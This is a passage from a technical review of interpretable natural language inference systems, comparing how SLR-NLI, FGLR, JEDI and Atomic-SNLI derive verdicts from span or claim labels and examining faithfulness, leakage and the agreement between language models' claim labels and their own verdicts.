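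A combined span can also cover the entire hypothesis. "The church has cracks in the ceiling" splits into "the church", "has cracks" and "in the ceiling", so a run of three pieces is the whole sentence. Stacey and colleagues write that SLR-NLI neither trains nor evaluates on full pairs, but they describe no step that excludes such a span. If that span were the only one with a contradiction label, the explanation would be faithful but would add almost nothing to the verdict that the hypothesis contradicts the premise. Their displays reduce the problem by showing a longer span only when it contains no shorter span that explains the decision.

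### Splitting the premise instead

Stacey and colleagues designed SLR-NLI for short premises and hypotheses of about one sentence. For FGLR they used Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a harder dataset with premises several sentences long. Its hypotheses are single sentences, so they left the hypotheses whole and split the premises.

FGLR uses GPT-3 to list all the facts that the premise states explicitly. It then pairs each fact with the full hypothesis and scores the pair with two detectors built like those in SLR-NLI. One detects facts that contradict the hypothesis, and the other detects facts that entail it.

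The rule for computing the verdict depends on which text the system splits. If it splits the hypothesis, the premise has to support every part for the verdict to be entailment. If it splits the premise, one fact that supports the whole hypothesis is enough, even if the other facts are irrelevant.

| Verdict | SLR-NLI: hypothesis split into spans | FGLR: premise split into facts |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The premise contradicts at least one span | At least one fact contradicts the hypothesis |
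| Entailment | No span is contradictory or neutral | No fact contradicts the hypothesis, and at least one entails it |
| Neutral | At least one span is neutral, and none is contradictory | No fact contradicts or entails the hypothesis |

FGLR's rule relies on the inference that if the premise implies a fact, and the fact entails the hypothesis, then the premise entails the hypothesis. The same holds for contradiction. This requires only that the premise imply each fact on the list, so a fact that the language model invents can cause a false verdict of entailment or contradiction.

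The reverse does not hold, because a hypothesis may follow from two facts together but from neither alone. If a premise states that Ana is older than Mia and that Mia is older than Zoe, it entails "Ana is older than Zoe". Each fact alone leaves that open, so the rule returns neutral. SLR-NLI avoids this problem because each span of the hypothesis is compared with the whole premise. FGLR can handle the earlier hypothesis that both sisters are swimming, which the strict rule failed on, because the fact that exactly one of them is swimming contradicts it directly. Each system leaves one text whole, and any reasoning that combines parts of that text happens when the model predicts a single label.

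Stacey and colleagues compared FGLR with several alternatives, all built on the classifier DeBERTa-base and trained on ANLI. FactAI applies the premise rule to generated facts but labels them with an ordinary classifier trained on whole premises. SenAI does the same with the premise's own sentences. SenLR also uses sentences, but trains on them as FGLR trains on facts. None of the systems was trained on the ConTRoL, RTE or WNLI datasets.

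| System | Parts of the premise | ANLI | ConTRoL | RTE | WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-base | None (reads it whole) | 58.5% | 53.7% | 85.0% | 59.6% |
| SenAI | Sentences | 57.7% | 50.0% | 81.7% | 60.6% |
| SenLR | Sentences | 59.1% | 53.4% | 83.7% | 53.8% |
| FactAI | Facts | 54.9% | 46.6% | 77.2% | 74.6% |
| FGLR | Facts | 60.7% | 49.1% | 80.8% | 70.7% |

On ANLI, FGLR beat the classifier that reads whole premises by about two points. The improvement came from training on the generated facts and from one extra fact that FGLR adds at test time. Generated facts alone did not help, since FactAI was the least accurate system in the table. Outside ANLI, FGLR was more than four points worse than plain DeBERTa on ConTRoL and RTE, and 11 points better on WNLI.

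The advantage on ANLI also depends on the classifier. With DeBERTa-large, FGLR scored 67.7%, slightly below the plain classifier's 68.1%. Part of the gain with DeBERTa-base may not come from splitting the premise, because FGLR's training method raised accuracy to 59.3% even when the researchers left the premise whole. The results suggest that a system can compute its verdicts from labels without losing much accuracy on data like its training data.

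### What the guarantee covers

Both systems compute the verdict from the labels by a fixed rule, so anyone who has the labels can recover the verdict, and nothing in the network can change it without changing a label. The same is true of any program that applies a fixed rule to discrete labels, including the one in Huang's *Atomic-SNLI*. Srikanth and Rudinger applied such a rule to language models' claim labels and describe this approach as more interpretable, though possibly less reliable, than asking for the verdict directly. Soft aggregation gives a weaker guarantee because every claim's probability can contribute a little to the result.

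The guarantee identifies which parts determined the verdict, but those parts may not be necessary for it. If the strict rule had produced the verdict for the two men cutting grass by hand, either of the two contradiction labels would have been enough on its own. Asking which one the system relied on would make no sense, because the rule treats them alike.

Some verdicts are defaults that no particular part triggers. SLR-NLI returns entailment when neither detector finds anything, and its display is then blank. FGLR likewise defaults to neutral. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, include default classes among the ways a faithful explanation can mislead. A person who sees no flagged spans may conclude that the system found support for every part of the hypothesis, when it only failed to find a problem.

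The labels can also be wrong while the verdict is right. In the premise of one ANLI example, the Toronto Sun Publishing Corporation acquired the *Ottawa Sun* newspaper in 1988, and Postmedia acquired Sun Media's papers in 2015. In the hypothesis, the Toronto company bought the newspaper in the late nineties. FactAI correctly labelled the 1988 fact as a contradiction, but it gave the Postmedia fact the same label, although a sale in 2015 doesn't rule out an earlier one in the nineties. The verdict of contradiction was correct, and a list of the facts responsible for it would be faithful, but the list would include the Postmedia fact, which is a bad reason for the verdict.

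Stacey and colleagues measured how common such mistakes are in FGLR. People labelled every fact in 100 validation examples, and the researchers compared those labels with the output of two training runs each of FGLR and FactAI. They chose runs in which the two systems' verdicts were equally accurate, and left out FGLR's extra fact. Only 24% of FGLR's entailment labels were correct, compared with 44% of FactAI's. For contradiction labels, the figures were 68% for FGLR and 55% for FactAI.

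FGLR's training rule probably contributes to the low figure for entailment. When the correct verdict is entailment, the rule requires a high entailment score for at least one fact. But when Stacey and colleagues reviewed 100 validation examples, they found that in 46% of them no single fact from the ordinary list implied the hypothesis. They do not state that these were all entailment examples, but the percentage makes little sense otherwise. In such cases, training rewards the network for a label that is false by strict standards. They observed the result in FGLR's output, which often labels a fact as entailing a hypothesis that it only makes likely.

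The guarantee does not cover how the network arrives at each label. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that each span decision is no more interpretable than an ordinary neural network's, and that word associations may still influence it. Still, it is useful to know which label to distrust. When a premise mentioned a tattooed basketball player without giving a gender, SLR-NLI treated the span "a man" as entailed. Unlike the verdict alone, the span labels show where the network inferred something that the premise did not state.

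### Reasoning before the labels

The extra fact in FGLR raises a harder problem. At test time, a version of GPT-3 uses the premise and hypothesis to write one more fact from the premise that can help verify the hypothesis. The detectors then score this fact along with the others.

In one example, the premise describes an album by the singer Marina Prior, and the hypothesis is that the album hit number 23 in 1992. The ordinary list has one fact about its release in November 1992 and another about its peak at number 23. The extra fact combines them, stating that the album was released in November 1992 and peaked at number 23. Stacey and colleagues intended this, so that the system would not have to reason across several facts. But a language model had already done part of that reasoning by choosing which details to combine. The label covers only the last step, from the combined fact to the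 hypothesis.

This step accounts for all of FGLR's advantage over plain DeBERTa-base. Without the extra fact, FGLR's accuracy on ANLI was 58.4%, almost the same as the plain classifier's. No single fact implied the hypothesis in 21% of reviewed examples with the extra fact and 46% without it.

Jacovi and Goldberg analysed a similar problem in systems where one component selects words from a text and another makes a prediction from those words alone. Such systems count as faithful by the usual standard, because the second component receives only the selected words. But the first component processes the whole text, so it may in effect determine the answer first and then select words that lead the second component to it. Jacovi and Goldberg call this hidden sequence "predict-select-predict".

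They give the example of a film review that mentions the history of Iran and calls the film disappointingly short. The selector might treat the review as negative because of the word "Iran", but pass on only "disappointed". The explanation would look reasonable, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the prediction.

Their experiments show that selected words can carry unintended information. They gave a new classifier only the positions of the selected words and had it guess the original system's prediction. For one system that classified film reviews, the new classifier guessed correctly 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. As they point out, this shows that the system's design did not prevent it from using the positions, not that it did use them.

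FGLR is less exposed to this than the systems they studied. Nobody trained the language model to produce correct ANLI verdicts, so its training was less likely to make it steer the detectors. Stacey and colleagues also kept the extra facts out of the training data, partly to save money and partly to stop the detectors from learning patterns in the facts' wording that give away the answer. The two components are therefore unlikely to share a private code. The language model can still determine the verdict openly, by writing a fact that agrees or conflicts with the hypothesis more clearly than the premise does.

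FGLR therefore guarantees that certain listed facts determined the verdict, but this guarantee doesn't cover the step from the premise to the list. SenLR has no such step, because its parts are the premise's own sentences and no language model sees the hypothesis beforehand. It scored 59.1% on ANLI, still slightly above the plain classifier. Its explanations are coarser, though, since a long sentence may contain several facts.

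### Later systems

Popovič and Färber (2025), in *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*, built JEDI, a successor to FGLR that marks and labels spans of the premise instead of writing facts, so it can't invent a fact. JEDI uses FGLR's rule but classifies the whole pair before looking for spans. If the result is neutral, the system stops and returns neutral. If the result is contradiction or entailment, the system returns it only if at least one span has the same label.

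With DeBERTa-large, JEDI reached 65.6% on ANLI, compared with 67.7% for FGLR. When Popovič and Färber used the spans without the initial classification, accuracy fell to 59.7%. The initial classification alone scored 68.2%.

Popovič and Färber describe JEDI's predictions as faithfully interpretable because a reader can trace each one to a specific span. This is true of contradiction and entailment, which require both a matching span and agreement from the classification of the whole pair. A neutral verdict may have no span to trace it to. The labels are also less isolated than in SLR-NLI or FGLR, since JEDI's network processes the full premise and hypothesis before it represents any span, so each representation can carry information from the rest of the text.

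JEDI is closer to a design that Jacovi and Goldberg recommend, in which a model makes its prediction from the full text and then selects words that lead it to the same prediction. The words are presented as evidence for the prediction, not as its cause. JEDI's spans have much the same role, though the system defaults to neutral when it finds no span that agrees.

Research on images has found the same trade-off. In a concept-based model, one network predicts concepts that people understand, such as whether a bird has black wings, and another predicts the species from them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) discusses "leakage", where the representation of a concept carries information beyond the concept itself. It cites earlier evidence that a network can predict a concept accurately while using features that don't belong to it. Using yes-or-no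 concepts instead of probabilities does not necessarily prevent leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that even a modest number of meaningless random yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about the data.

SLR-NLI and FGLR are partly protected against this because their last step is a fixed rule rather than a second network that could learn to exploit hidden information. But their detectors learn from verdicts, so training rewards any label that leads to the right verdict, whatever the reason for the label.

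Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to them loses accuracy. The two later additions fit that argument. FGLR's extra fact added 2.3 points and JEDI's initial classification added 5.9, in each case by letting the system use information that its separately labelled parts had missed. But the versions without these additions are better for someone who needs to know exactly what produced a verdict.

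Feng and Bikakis keep the last step strict by leaving it to their logic solver. They train only the network that links the parts of the two formulae. Like the detectors in SLR-NLI, it learns from verdicts alone. On SNLI the system scored 78.2%, against 85.2% for the same kind of network reading whole sentences, and on MultiNLI the gap was about 18 points. Part of the loss comes from the translation into logic, which omitted or distorted meaning in 54% of the SNLI errors they examined.

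Feng and Bikakis also tested the link network on single pairs of parts. On pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI, it recognised at least 96% of the entailments but only 29% to 45% of the neutral pairs, so it often linked parts that had no real connection. They explain that several sets of links can produce the same verdict, so a correct verdict doesn't show that the links are right. SLR-NLI and FGLR had the same weakness, and a formal solver does not remove it.

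*Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a hybrid system in which a language model gives an initial verdict and a theorem prover checks derivations. It does not treat a validated derivation as a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning. The prover can check only whether an inference follows from the formulae the system generated, so a proof can be valid even when the system has mistranslated the text into those formulae.

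A system that computes its verdict from labels might also serve as a stand-in for a model that doesn't. Braun and Kunz (2024), in *A Hypothesis-Driven Framework for the Analysis of Self-Rationalising Models*, tested this with GPT-3.5. They guessed that GPT-3.5 compares phrases from the premise with phrases from the hypothesis, labels each pair, and combines the labels by fixed rules. They built a small model that does this with five kinds of phrase: subject, verb, object, location and clothing. It returns contradiction if any pair conflicts, and entailment if every phrase in the hypothesis follows from some phrase in the premise.

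They then compared the stand-in's verdicts and explanations with GPT-3.5's and found no strong similarity. This is weak evidence about how GPT-3.5 works, because the stand-in was crude. It represented each phrase by adding up the vectors of its words, and it could process only the 31% of e-SNLI examples with simple enough sentences. A better stand-in might agree with GPT-3.5 much more often. Even then, its phrase labels would be guaranteed to explain only its own verdicts, and experiments on GPT-3.5 would still have to test whether they also explained GPT-3.5's.

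## What did training on claim labels achieve in Atomic-SNLI?

The detectors in SLR-NLI and FGLR learned from verdicts alone, so training rewarded a wrong label whenever it led to the right verdict. An obvious remedy is to train on labelled claims, and Huang built the Atomic-SNLI dataset to do this in January 2026. Huang concluded that models trained on it give "transparent, explainable results at the fact level". That conclusion depends on how good the claim labels are and how the system derives a verdict from them.

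### Where the labels came from

Huang split the SNLI hypotheses with DecModel, a small decomposer trained with the quality scores from *DecMetrics* (2025). One of those scores is an inference model's probability that the claims together support the original text. If a hypothesis yielded a single claim, that claim kept SNLI's label. For the rest, Huang used an off-the-shelf classifier, nli-deberta-v3-base, as a filter.

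| Claim label | Claims from the split hypotheses | Added claims |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Claims from entailed hypotheses, if the filter's entailment probability was above 0.5 | None |
| Neutral | Claims with a neutral probability above 0.5 | Claims from other pairs that share words with the premise, again above 0.5 |
| Contradiction | Claims with a contradiction probability above 0.5 | Entailed claims rewritten by the language model Qwen3-32B, if several classifiers all put contradiction above 0.5 |

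The entailment labels follow logically from SNLI's labels, because a premise that entails a hypothesis also entails each of its claims, provided the split is exact. A contradicted hypothesis usually contains some supported claims, and SNLI does not record which ones, so the neutral and contradiction labels cannot be derived in the same way. They rely on the filter's judgement instead of a person's, and a model trained on them partly learns to imitate the filter, including its mistakes. The threshold is also lenient, so a claim with a neutral probability of 0.51 enters the training data with the same label as one at 0.99.

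The rewritten claims may teach a model the shortcut of treating negative words as signs of contradiction. Both examples in the prompt for Qwen3-32B create a contradiction by putting "No" at the front, as when "Some men are playing a sport" becomes "No men are playing a sport". In SNLI, "nobody" already appears mostly in contradictions, and many rewrites like these would strengthen the association between negation and contradiction. Huang does not report checking for this shortcut.

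Nobody labelled the claims in the test set either. The set keeps SNLI's verdict for each hypothesis and adds only the list of claims. The experiments therefore measure the accuracy of verdicts, and the accuracy of claim labels only where a hypothesis consists of one claim.

### What the training improved

Of the 9,824 test hypotheses, 8,767 (89.2%) yielded a single claim, 881 yielded two, 149 three, 25 four and 2 five. When a hypothesis has only one claim, that claim's label is the same as the verdict, so printing it doesn't explain the verdict. DecModel splits hypotheses much less finely than the language model that found six claims in "two men cut grass by hand".

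Huang trained three small models on SNLI and again on Atomic-SNLI. Each model then judged the claims one at a time, and Huang added up the model's probabilities to reach a verdict. The table gives the accuracy with each training set.

| Model | Two claims | Three claims | Four claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-xsmall | 84.22% → 85.93% | 76.51% → 86.58% | 88% → 72% |
| ELECTRA-small | 81.61% → 83.09% | 71.81% → 79.87% | 88% → 76% |
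| BERT-base | 84.34% → 84.79% | 75.17% → 82.55% | 88% → 64% |

DeBERTa's ten-point gain on hypotheses with three claims amounts to 15 hypotheses, and so does its gain on those with two. BERT's gain on two-claim hypotheses is four out of 881, which could easily be chance. All three models got worse on four-claim hypotheses, by three to six out of 25. Huang attributes this drop to a shortage of training examples with that many claims. But Atomic-SNLI was made from SNLI's own hypotheses, so four-claim hypotheses are rare in both datasets, and the models trained on plain SNLI still got 22 of the 25 right.

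The gains on three claims are large enough to take seriously, and they appear in all three models. Their cause is less clear, because Atomic-SNLI has 14% more training examples than SNLI and the paper does not separate the effect of the extra data from the effect of the claim labels.

The paper also doesn't make this comparison for the strict rule. Under that rule, a ready-made DeBERTa-v3-xsmall classifier reached 90.95% on the whole test set, while the version trained on Atomic-SNLI reached 89.6%, calculated from the paper's results. The ready-made classifier had also been trained on MultiNLI, so the two were not evenly matched, but these figures give little reason to think that the new labels made the strict rule work better.

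### Three routes to a verdict

Huang reports results for the strict rule, for summed probabilities, and for a model that reads the whole hypothesis.

| Method | Two claims | Three claims |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 77.07% (679 of 881) | 77.85% (116 of 149) |
| Summed probabilities | 80.59% (710) | 82.55% (123) |
| Whole hypothesis | 88.42% (779) | 89.26% (133) |

The first two rows come from DeBERTa-v3-xsmall trained on Atomic-SNLI. Their results for single-claim hypotheses are identical, as expected if both rules used the same model's output. The paper does not name the model in the third row. That model's accuracy over the whole test set works out to 90.8%, which matches none of the four ready-made classifiers in the study, so Huang probably trained it. If its training data was plain SNLI, the gap between the third row and the first two reflects differences in both training and method.

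The second row also differs from the earlier comparison, which reports 85.93% on two claims and 86.58% on three for the same model and method, or 47 and 6 more correct verdicts. Huang does not explain the difference, which may come from separate training runs. Even with the higher figures, whole-hypothesis judging leads by about two and a half points.

For hypotheses with two or three claims, Huang calls the results of claim-by-claim and whole-hypothesis judging "comparable" and prefers claim-by-claim judging for its interpretability. That description is fair for the higher figures, but with the lower ones, claim-by-claim judging gives 69 fewer correct verdicts out of 881 on two-claim hypotheses.

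### Why did the strict rule miss so many entailments?

The strict rule errs mostly on entailed hypotheses. Recall, the share of entailed hypotheses that a method labels correctly, falls sharply under this rule as the number of claims grows. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Claims | Strict rule | Expected from independent errors | Whole hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
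| One | 90.58% | | 90.16% |
| Two | 49.03% (126 of 257) | 82.0% | 80.54% |
| Three | 20.69% (6 of 29) | 74.3% | 68.97% |
| Four | 0% (0 of 12) | 67.3% | 66.67% |

As Huang points out, one wrong claim label is enough to make the strict rule reject an entailed hypothesis, but this does not account for such a large drop. If the model also recognised 90.58% of entailed claims in longer hypotheses, and its errors were independent, it would label all three claims correctly with probability 0.9058³, or about 74%. That would be 21 or 22 of the 29 hypotheses, but the model got only six.

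Dependence between the errors can't explain the whole gap, because even in the worst case the rule would accept about 72% (1 − 3 × 0.0942). Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the much larger group of two-claim hypotheses shows the same pattern.

The model must therefore have been worse at labelling claims from longer hypotheses. The strict rule rejected 23 of the 29 entailed three-claim hypotheses, so at least 23 of their 87 claims, or 26%, had a label other than entailment. For two-claim hypotheses, the minimum is 131 of 514 claims, or 25%, while the rate for single-claim hypotheses is 9%. Eight of the 23 rejected hypotheses received a contradiction verdict, so the model must have labelled at least one claim in each as a contradiction.

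Part of the explanation is that longer hypotheses are harder. Recall fell for whole-hypothesis judging too, but only to 69% on three claims.

The split may account for more of it. In one of the paper's examples, the hypothesis describes a girl swinging "rather high, on a swing with blue ropes", and DecModel produces the claim "The girl is rather high". Without the swing, the claim's meaning is unclear, so a neutral label would be reasonable.

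SNLI's loose standard for entailment could have a similar effect. If the premise makes one detail of an entailed caption probable but not certain, a model that judges that detail on its own may be more likely to label it neutral.

The training data could also have made a model less likely to choose entailment. The filter removed entailed claims that it rated as doubtful, and these were probably the difficult ones. Entailment made up only 27% of the training labels, against 37% for neutral and 36% for contradiction, and the rewritten contradictions differ from entailed claims by a word or two. However, single-claim recall stayed above 90%.

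People could label the 87 claims to show which of these explanations is right, but Huang reports no such labels. Whichever is right, in 23 of the 29 cases the list contained a wrong label or a faulty claim, or SNLI's verdict was too generous. These are the hypotheses for which a list of claims has something to explain.

The strict rule is still useful to a cautious reader. All six of its entailment verdicts on three-claim hypotheses were correct, as were 126 of its 135 on two-claim hypotheses. It also identified all 44 contradictions among the three-claim hypotheses, but with 18 false alarms.

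### What summing does to a contradicted claim

Soft aggregation combines the model's probabilities for each claim instead of its discrete labels. Huang adds up the three probabilities across all the claims and returns the label with the largest total. The effect is easiest to see with the men in the courtyard, who in the hypothesis are throwing books and talking. Suppose that the model produced these probabilities:

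| Claim | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men are talking outside. | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Men are in a courtyard. | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Men are throwing books. | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Total | 1.85 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

Summing gives a verdict of entailment, although the third claim is labelled a contradiction. Averaging would give the same verdict, because dividing the totals by three does not change their order. The model assigns the third claim a 5% chance of being true, and the hypothesis can be no more likely than that claim.

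In the published results, summing often returned entailment for hypotheses that had at least one claim with a different label. Among three-claim hypotheses, summing returned entailment for 18, while the strict rule, which requires every claim to be labelled entailment, returned it for six. Those six are among the 18, because entailment has the largest total whenever it is the most probable label for every claim. The other 12 each had at least one claim with a different label, as did 56 of the 191 two-claim hypotheses for which summing returned entailment.

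When a verdict overruled the labels, it was usually correct. This was true of 40 of the 56 two-claim verdicts and 7 of the 12 three-claim verdicts. Huang describes this as error tolerance, because one mistaken label no longer decides the outcome. The method is more accurate, but it weakens the explanation, because a reader who sees an entailment verdict above a list that includes a contradicted claim has no explanation of the verdict.

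A system that sums probabilities could explain its verdict faithfully by printing them and their totals, since these determine the verdict. But the reader would then learn that two supported claims outweighed a contradicted one, and few people would accept that as a reason for entailment.

Neutral claims are treated with the same flaw. If the third row read 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, entailment would still have the highest total, 1.85 to 1.00, even though the premise leaves one detail open. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes a fact-checker that sums over five evidence sentences and leaves out the neutral probabilities, because four irrelevant sentences would otherwise outweigh one that supports the claim. That makes sense for evidence, but one neutral label among the claims in a hypothesis should be enough to rule out entailment.

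King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, tested combination rules on a related problem. They split the statement that an AI agent completed its task into necessary conditions and had a language model estimate the probability of each. They warn that, under an average, high confidence in most conditions can make up for low confidence in a required one. On 192 attempts at business-software tasks, the averaged confidence missed the actual success rate by 0.51, while the product of the probabilities missed it by 0.13. But the average was slightly better at ranking successes above failures. It seems to help identify attempts likely to fail while badly overstating the chance that every condition holds.

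Soft aggregation can also keep the structure of the strict rule. *Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) labels matching phrases in the premise and hypothesis. Its entailment score is the geometric mean of the phrases' entailment probabilities, so one low value lowers it sharply. Its contradiction score is the highest contradiction probability of any matched pair. Its neutral score is the highest neutral probability multiplied by one minus the contradiction score. For the three courtyard claims, these formulas give 0.34 for entailment, 0.85 for contradiction and 0.015 for neutral, so the verdict is contradiction.

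### Leakage through soft scores

Soft scores cause a similar problem in concept-based models, where they are a common source of leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* reports an experiment on images of handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. One network estimated the probabilities that an image showed a four and that it showed a five. A second network used only those two numbers to predict whether the digit was odd or even. The true answer to both concept questions was always "no", so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The first network had finished training before the odd-or-even task began, so it was not trained to pass on hints. But its probability for a four reflects how closely an image resembles a four, and that resemblance helps predict which other digit the image shows.

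Discrete labels remove most of this. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), a model with soft scores was highly accurate on two artificial datasets even though their concepts were useless for the task. With yes-or-no labels, accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected with such concepts.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the answer that soft scores contain and hard labels lack. This is written I(y; ĉ | c), where y is the answer, ĉ the scores and c the labels. The definition also applies to claims if y is the system's verdict. The scores add nothing under the strict rule, because the labels fix the verdict, but they can add a great deal under summing. If the two supported courtyard claims had each scored 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the claim about throwing books 0.02, 0.03 and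 0.95, the labels would be the same as before, but contradiction would now win by 1.15 to 1.02.

The comparison is limited because the digit experiment used a trained network that learned to exploit the extra information. Huang's sum involves no learning, and the claim classifier was never trained on summed verdicts, so the scores probably reflect ordinary uncertainty about each claim.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that training through an average is riskier. They replaced their formulas with a mean for every label and retrained the system. Accuracy on SNLI rose slightly, from 84.53% to 84.96%, but the score for agreement with people's phrase labels fell from 56.0 to 49.8. They attribute this drop to the phrase classifier's access to features of the whole sentence. The classifier could use those features to label every phrase with the verdict it predicted for the whole sentence,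 and the mean then pooled those labels.

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) identify a more general cause of leakage. If the last step of a model is too simple to express how the concepts determine the answer, training pushes the missing information into the concept scores. Leakage rose for this reason in seven of the nine groups of models they compared. A sum can't express the rule that one contradiction is enough to decide the verdict, so a classifier trained through a sum could reach the right verdict on the courtyard pair only by becoming less sure of the two supported claims. Huang avoids this pressure by training on claims separately, which is an advantage of the design.

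Researchers often test concept-based models by replacing a predicted concept with its true value and checking whether the answer improves. Summing does badly on this test. If a person confirms that the premise rules out throwing books, the third row of the first courtyard example becomes 0, 0 and 1, but entailment still has the higher total, 1.80 to contradiction's 1.10. If the person replaces the predictions for all three claims with their true values, the totals are 2 for entailment and 1 for contradiction.

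When the claim labels are certain, summing is a majority vote. Better claim labels would bring the strict rule closer to the right verdicts, but they could make summing worse, because summing's advantage in Huang's results depends on the model being wrong about many of the claims.

Espinosa Zarlenga defends some kinds of leakage, showing that leaky models can still respond well to corrections if they are trained with corrections, and arguing that a partial explanation is better than none. That defence is reasonable for a model whose answer changes when someone corrects a concept, but it is hard to extend to a sum that still returns entailment after a person has confirmed the contradiction.

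### The evidence for transparency

Huang supports the claim of transparency with three worked examples: the girl on the swing, the men in the courtyard, and some swimmers who jump into a pool. In the swimmers example, the premise supports the claim that they jump but does not mention the swim meet that appears in the hypothesis. The claim about the jump is therefore entailed, the claim about the swim meet is neutral, and the overall verdict is neutral.

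All three sets of labels fit their verdicts under the strict rule, but the main experiments used summing. Under summing, the verdict in the courtyard example could not have been contradiction if the model had given both supported claims an entailment probability above 0.75. The paper gives no probabilities for the examples and does not specify whether the labels came from a model or the author.

Three chosen examples can show what a good explanation looks like, but not how often the system produces one. Huang did not test faithfulness, either by editing a premise or a claim to see whether the verdict changed accordingly, or by counting the lists whose labels conflict with the overall verdict. The strict rule does not need such a test because its verdict depends only on the labels, but the summed verdicts do, and the paper's tables contain enough data to show that many of them would have failed.

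## Do a model's claim labels agree with its own verdict?

Huang's systems derived each verdict from claim labels. When a language model instead judges the whole hypothesis and each claim in separate queries, its claim labels may imply a different verdict from the one it gave. The model is logically consistent on a pair if applying the strict rule to its claim labels gives the same verdict as its judgement of the whole hypothesis.

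The main measurement comes from Srikanth and Rudinger, who tested six models available in 2024 on 1,000 pairs from SNLI.

### How the test worked

Llama 3 8B wrote the claims for all six models, 3,263 different ones in total. Its prompt asked for facts that strictly follow from the sentence and make sense on their own, and it included examples that the researchers had written by hand. They based the examples on a logical notation that gives each action a variable of its own. In this notation, "The juggler performs at a party" becomes

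∃x ∃e ∃y (juggler(x) ∧ perform(e) ∧ agent(e, x) ∧ party(y) ∧ at(e, y))

This means that there is a juggler x, a performance e and a party y, where x carries out e and e happens at y. The resulting claims therefore cover the action as well as the people and things involved.

Each model first judged the whole hypothesis against the premise, which gave its verdict. It then judged whether each claim follows from the hypothesis, and judged the claims it had accepted against the premise. All three steps used the same prompt and the same 12 worked examples from SNLI.

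The middle step is needed because a claim that doesn't follow from the hypothesis puts no constraint on the verdict. Llama 3 8B sometimes wrote such claims, and other models shouldn't be penalized for them. But if a model answers that "two men cut grass by hand" implies "there are two people who are men", and also that the premise contradicts this claim, then to be consistent, its verdict must be contradiction.

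A drawback is that each model labels its own list of claims, and a mistake in the middle step can make a sensible verdict look inconsistent. In one pair, a man in cycling gear rides down a paved trail, and the hypothesis is that he is riding on the sidewalk. GPT-4o's verdict was neutral, but it wrongly rejected the claim about the sidewalk as not following from the hypothesis. It labelled every remaining claim as entailed, so the strict rule gave entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger found wrong rejections in six of the 50 inconsistent cases they reviewed, and in all six GPT-4o's verdict was contradiction or neutral. A rejection could also hide an inconsistency if the model discards the one claim that conflicts with its verdict.

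### Results for six models

The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the verdicts that the strict rule derives from the model's claim labels.

| Model | Verdicts correct | Logical consistency | Consistency when verdict is right | Consistency when verdict is wrong | Derived verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8% | 84.0% | 86.8% | 59.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 87.9% | 89.6% | 74.8% | 81.9% |
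| Llama 3 70B | 87.7% | 84.2% | 89.5% | 46.3% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2% | 81.2% | 88.2% | 41.2% | 82.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2% | 80.9% | 85.9% | 54.4% | 78.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.1% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 46.9% | 74.9% |

A model's claim labels implied a different verdict from its own for between an eighth and a quarter of the pairs. Every model was also more accurate when it judged the whole hypothesis than when the rule combined its claim labels.

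Agreement also varied with the verdict. GPT-4o's claim labels agreed with 92.7% of its "neutral" verdicts but only 79.2% of its "contradiction" verdicts. In about a fifth of its contradiction verdicts, therefore, it labelled no accepted claim as contradicted, so a reader could not find the conflict in the list. The same was true of over a third of GPT-3.5 Turbo's contradiction verdicts. Llama 3 70B did better, with labels that agreed with 89.5% of its contradiction verdicts.

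### Is 88% agreement a lot?

A model can be right most of the time by either route, so some agreement is bound to occur. Srikanth and Rudinger don't calculate how much to expect, but their figures allow a rough comparison. GPT-4o's direct verdicts were right 88.5% of the time, and the verdicts derived from its claim labels were right 81.9% of the time. If the errors were independent, both verdicts would be right on 72.5% of pairs (0.885 × 0.819) and both wrong on 2.1% (0.115 × 0.181). They would then agree on at most 74.6% of pairs, even if they chose the same wrong label whenever both were wrong. They actually agreed on 87.9%. For each of the other five models, agreement exceeded the maximum calculated this way by 8 to 11 points.

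Srikanth and Rudinger describe models as more prone to inconsistency when the verdict is wrong. By the same reasoning, a drop in consistency is expected here, because a derived verdict can agree with a wrong verdict only by being wrong too, and derived verdicts were wrong only 15% to 25% of the time. If the errors were independent, consistency on wrong verdicts could not exceed those percentages. The observed range was 41.2% to 74.8%, so the direct and derived verdicts shared far more errors than chance would produce.

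For GPT-4o, the published percentages convert into these approximate counts:

| | Claim labels imply the same verdict | Claim labels imply another verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict right (885 pairs) | 793 | 92 |
| Verdict wrong (115 pairs) | 86 | 29 |

In 26 of the 29 pairs in the bottom right cell, the claim labels implied the correct answer. The 86 pairs in the bottom left cell are more troubling for a reader, because the labels agree with the verdict and both are wrong by SNLI's standard.

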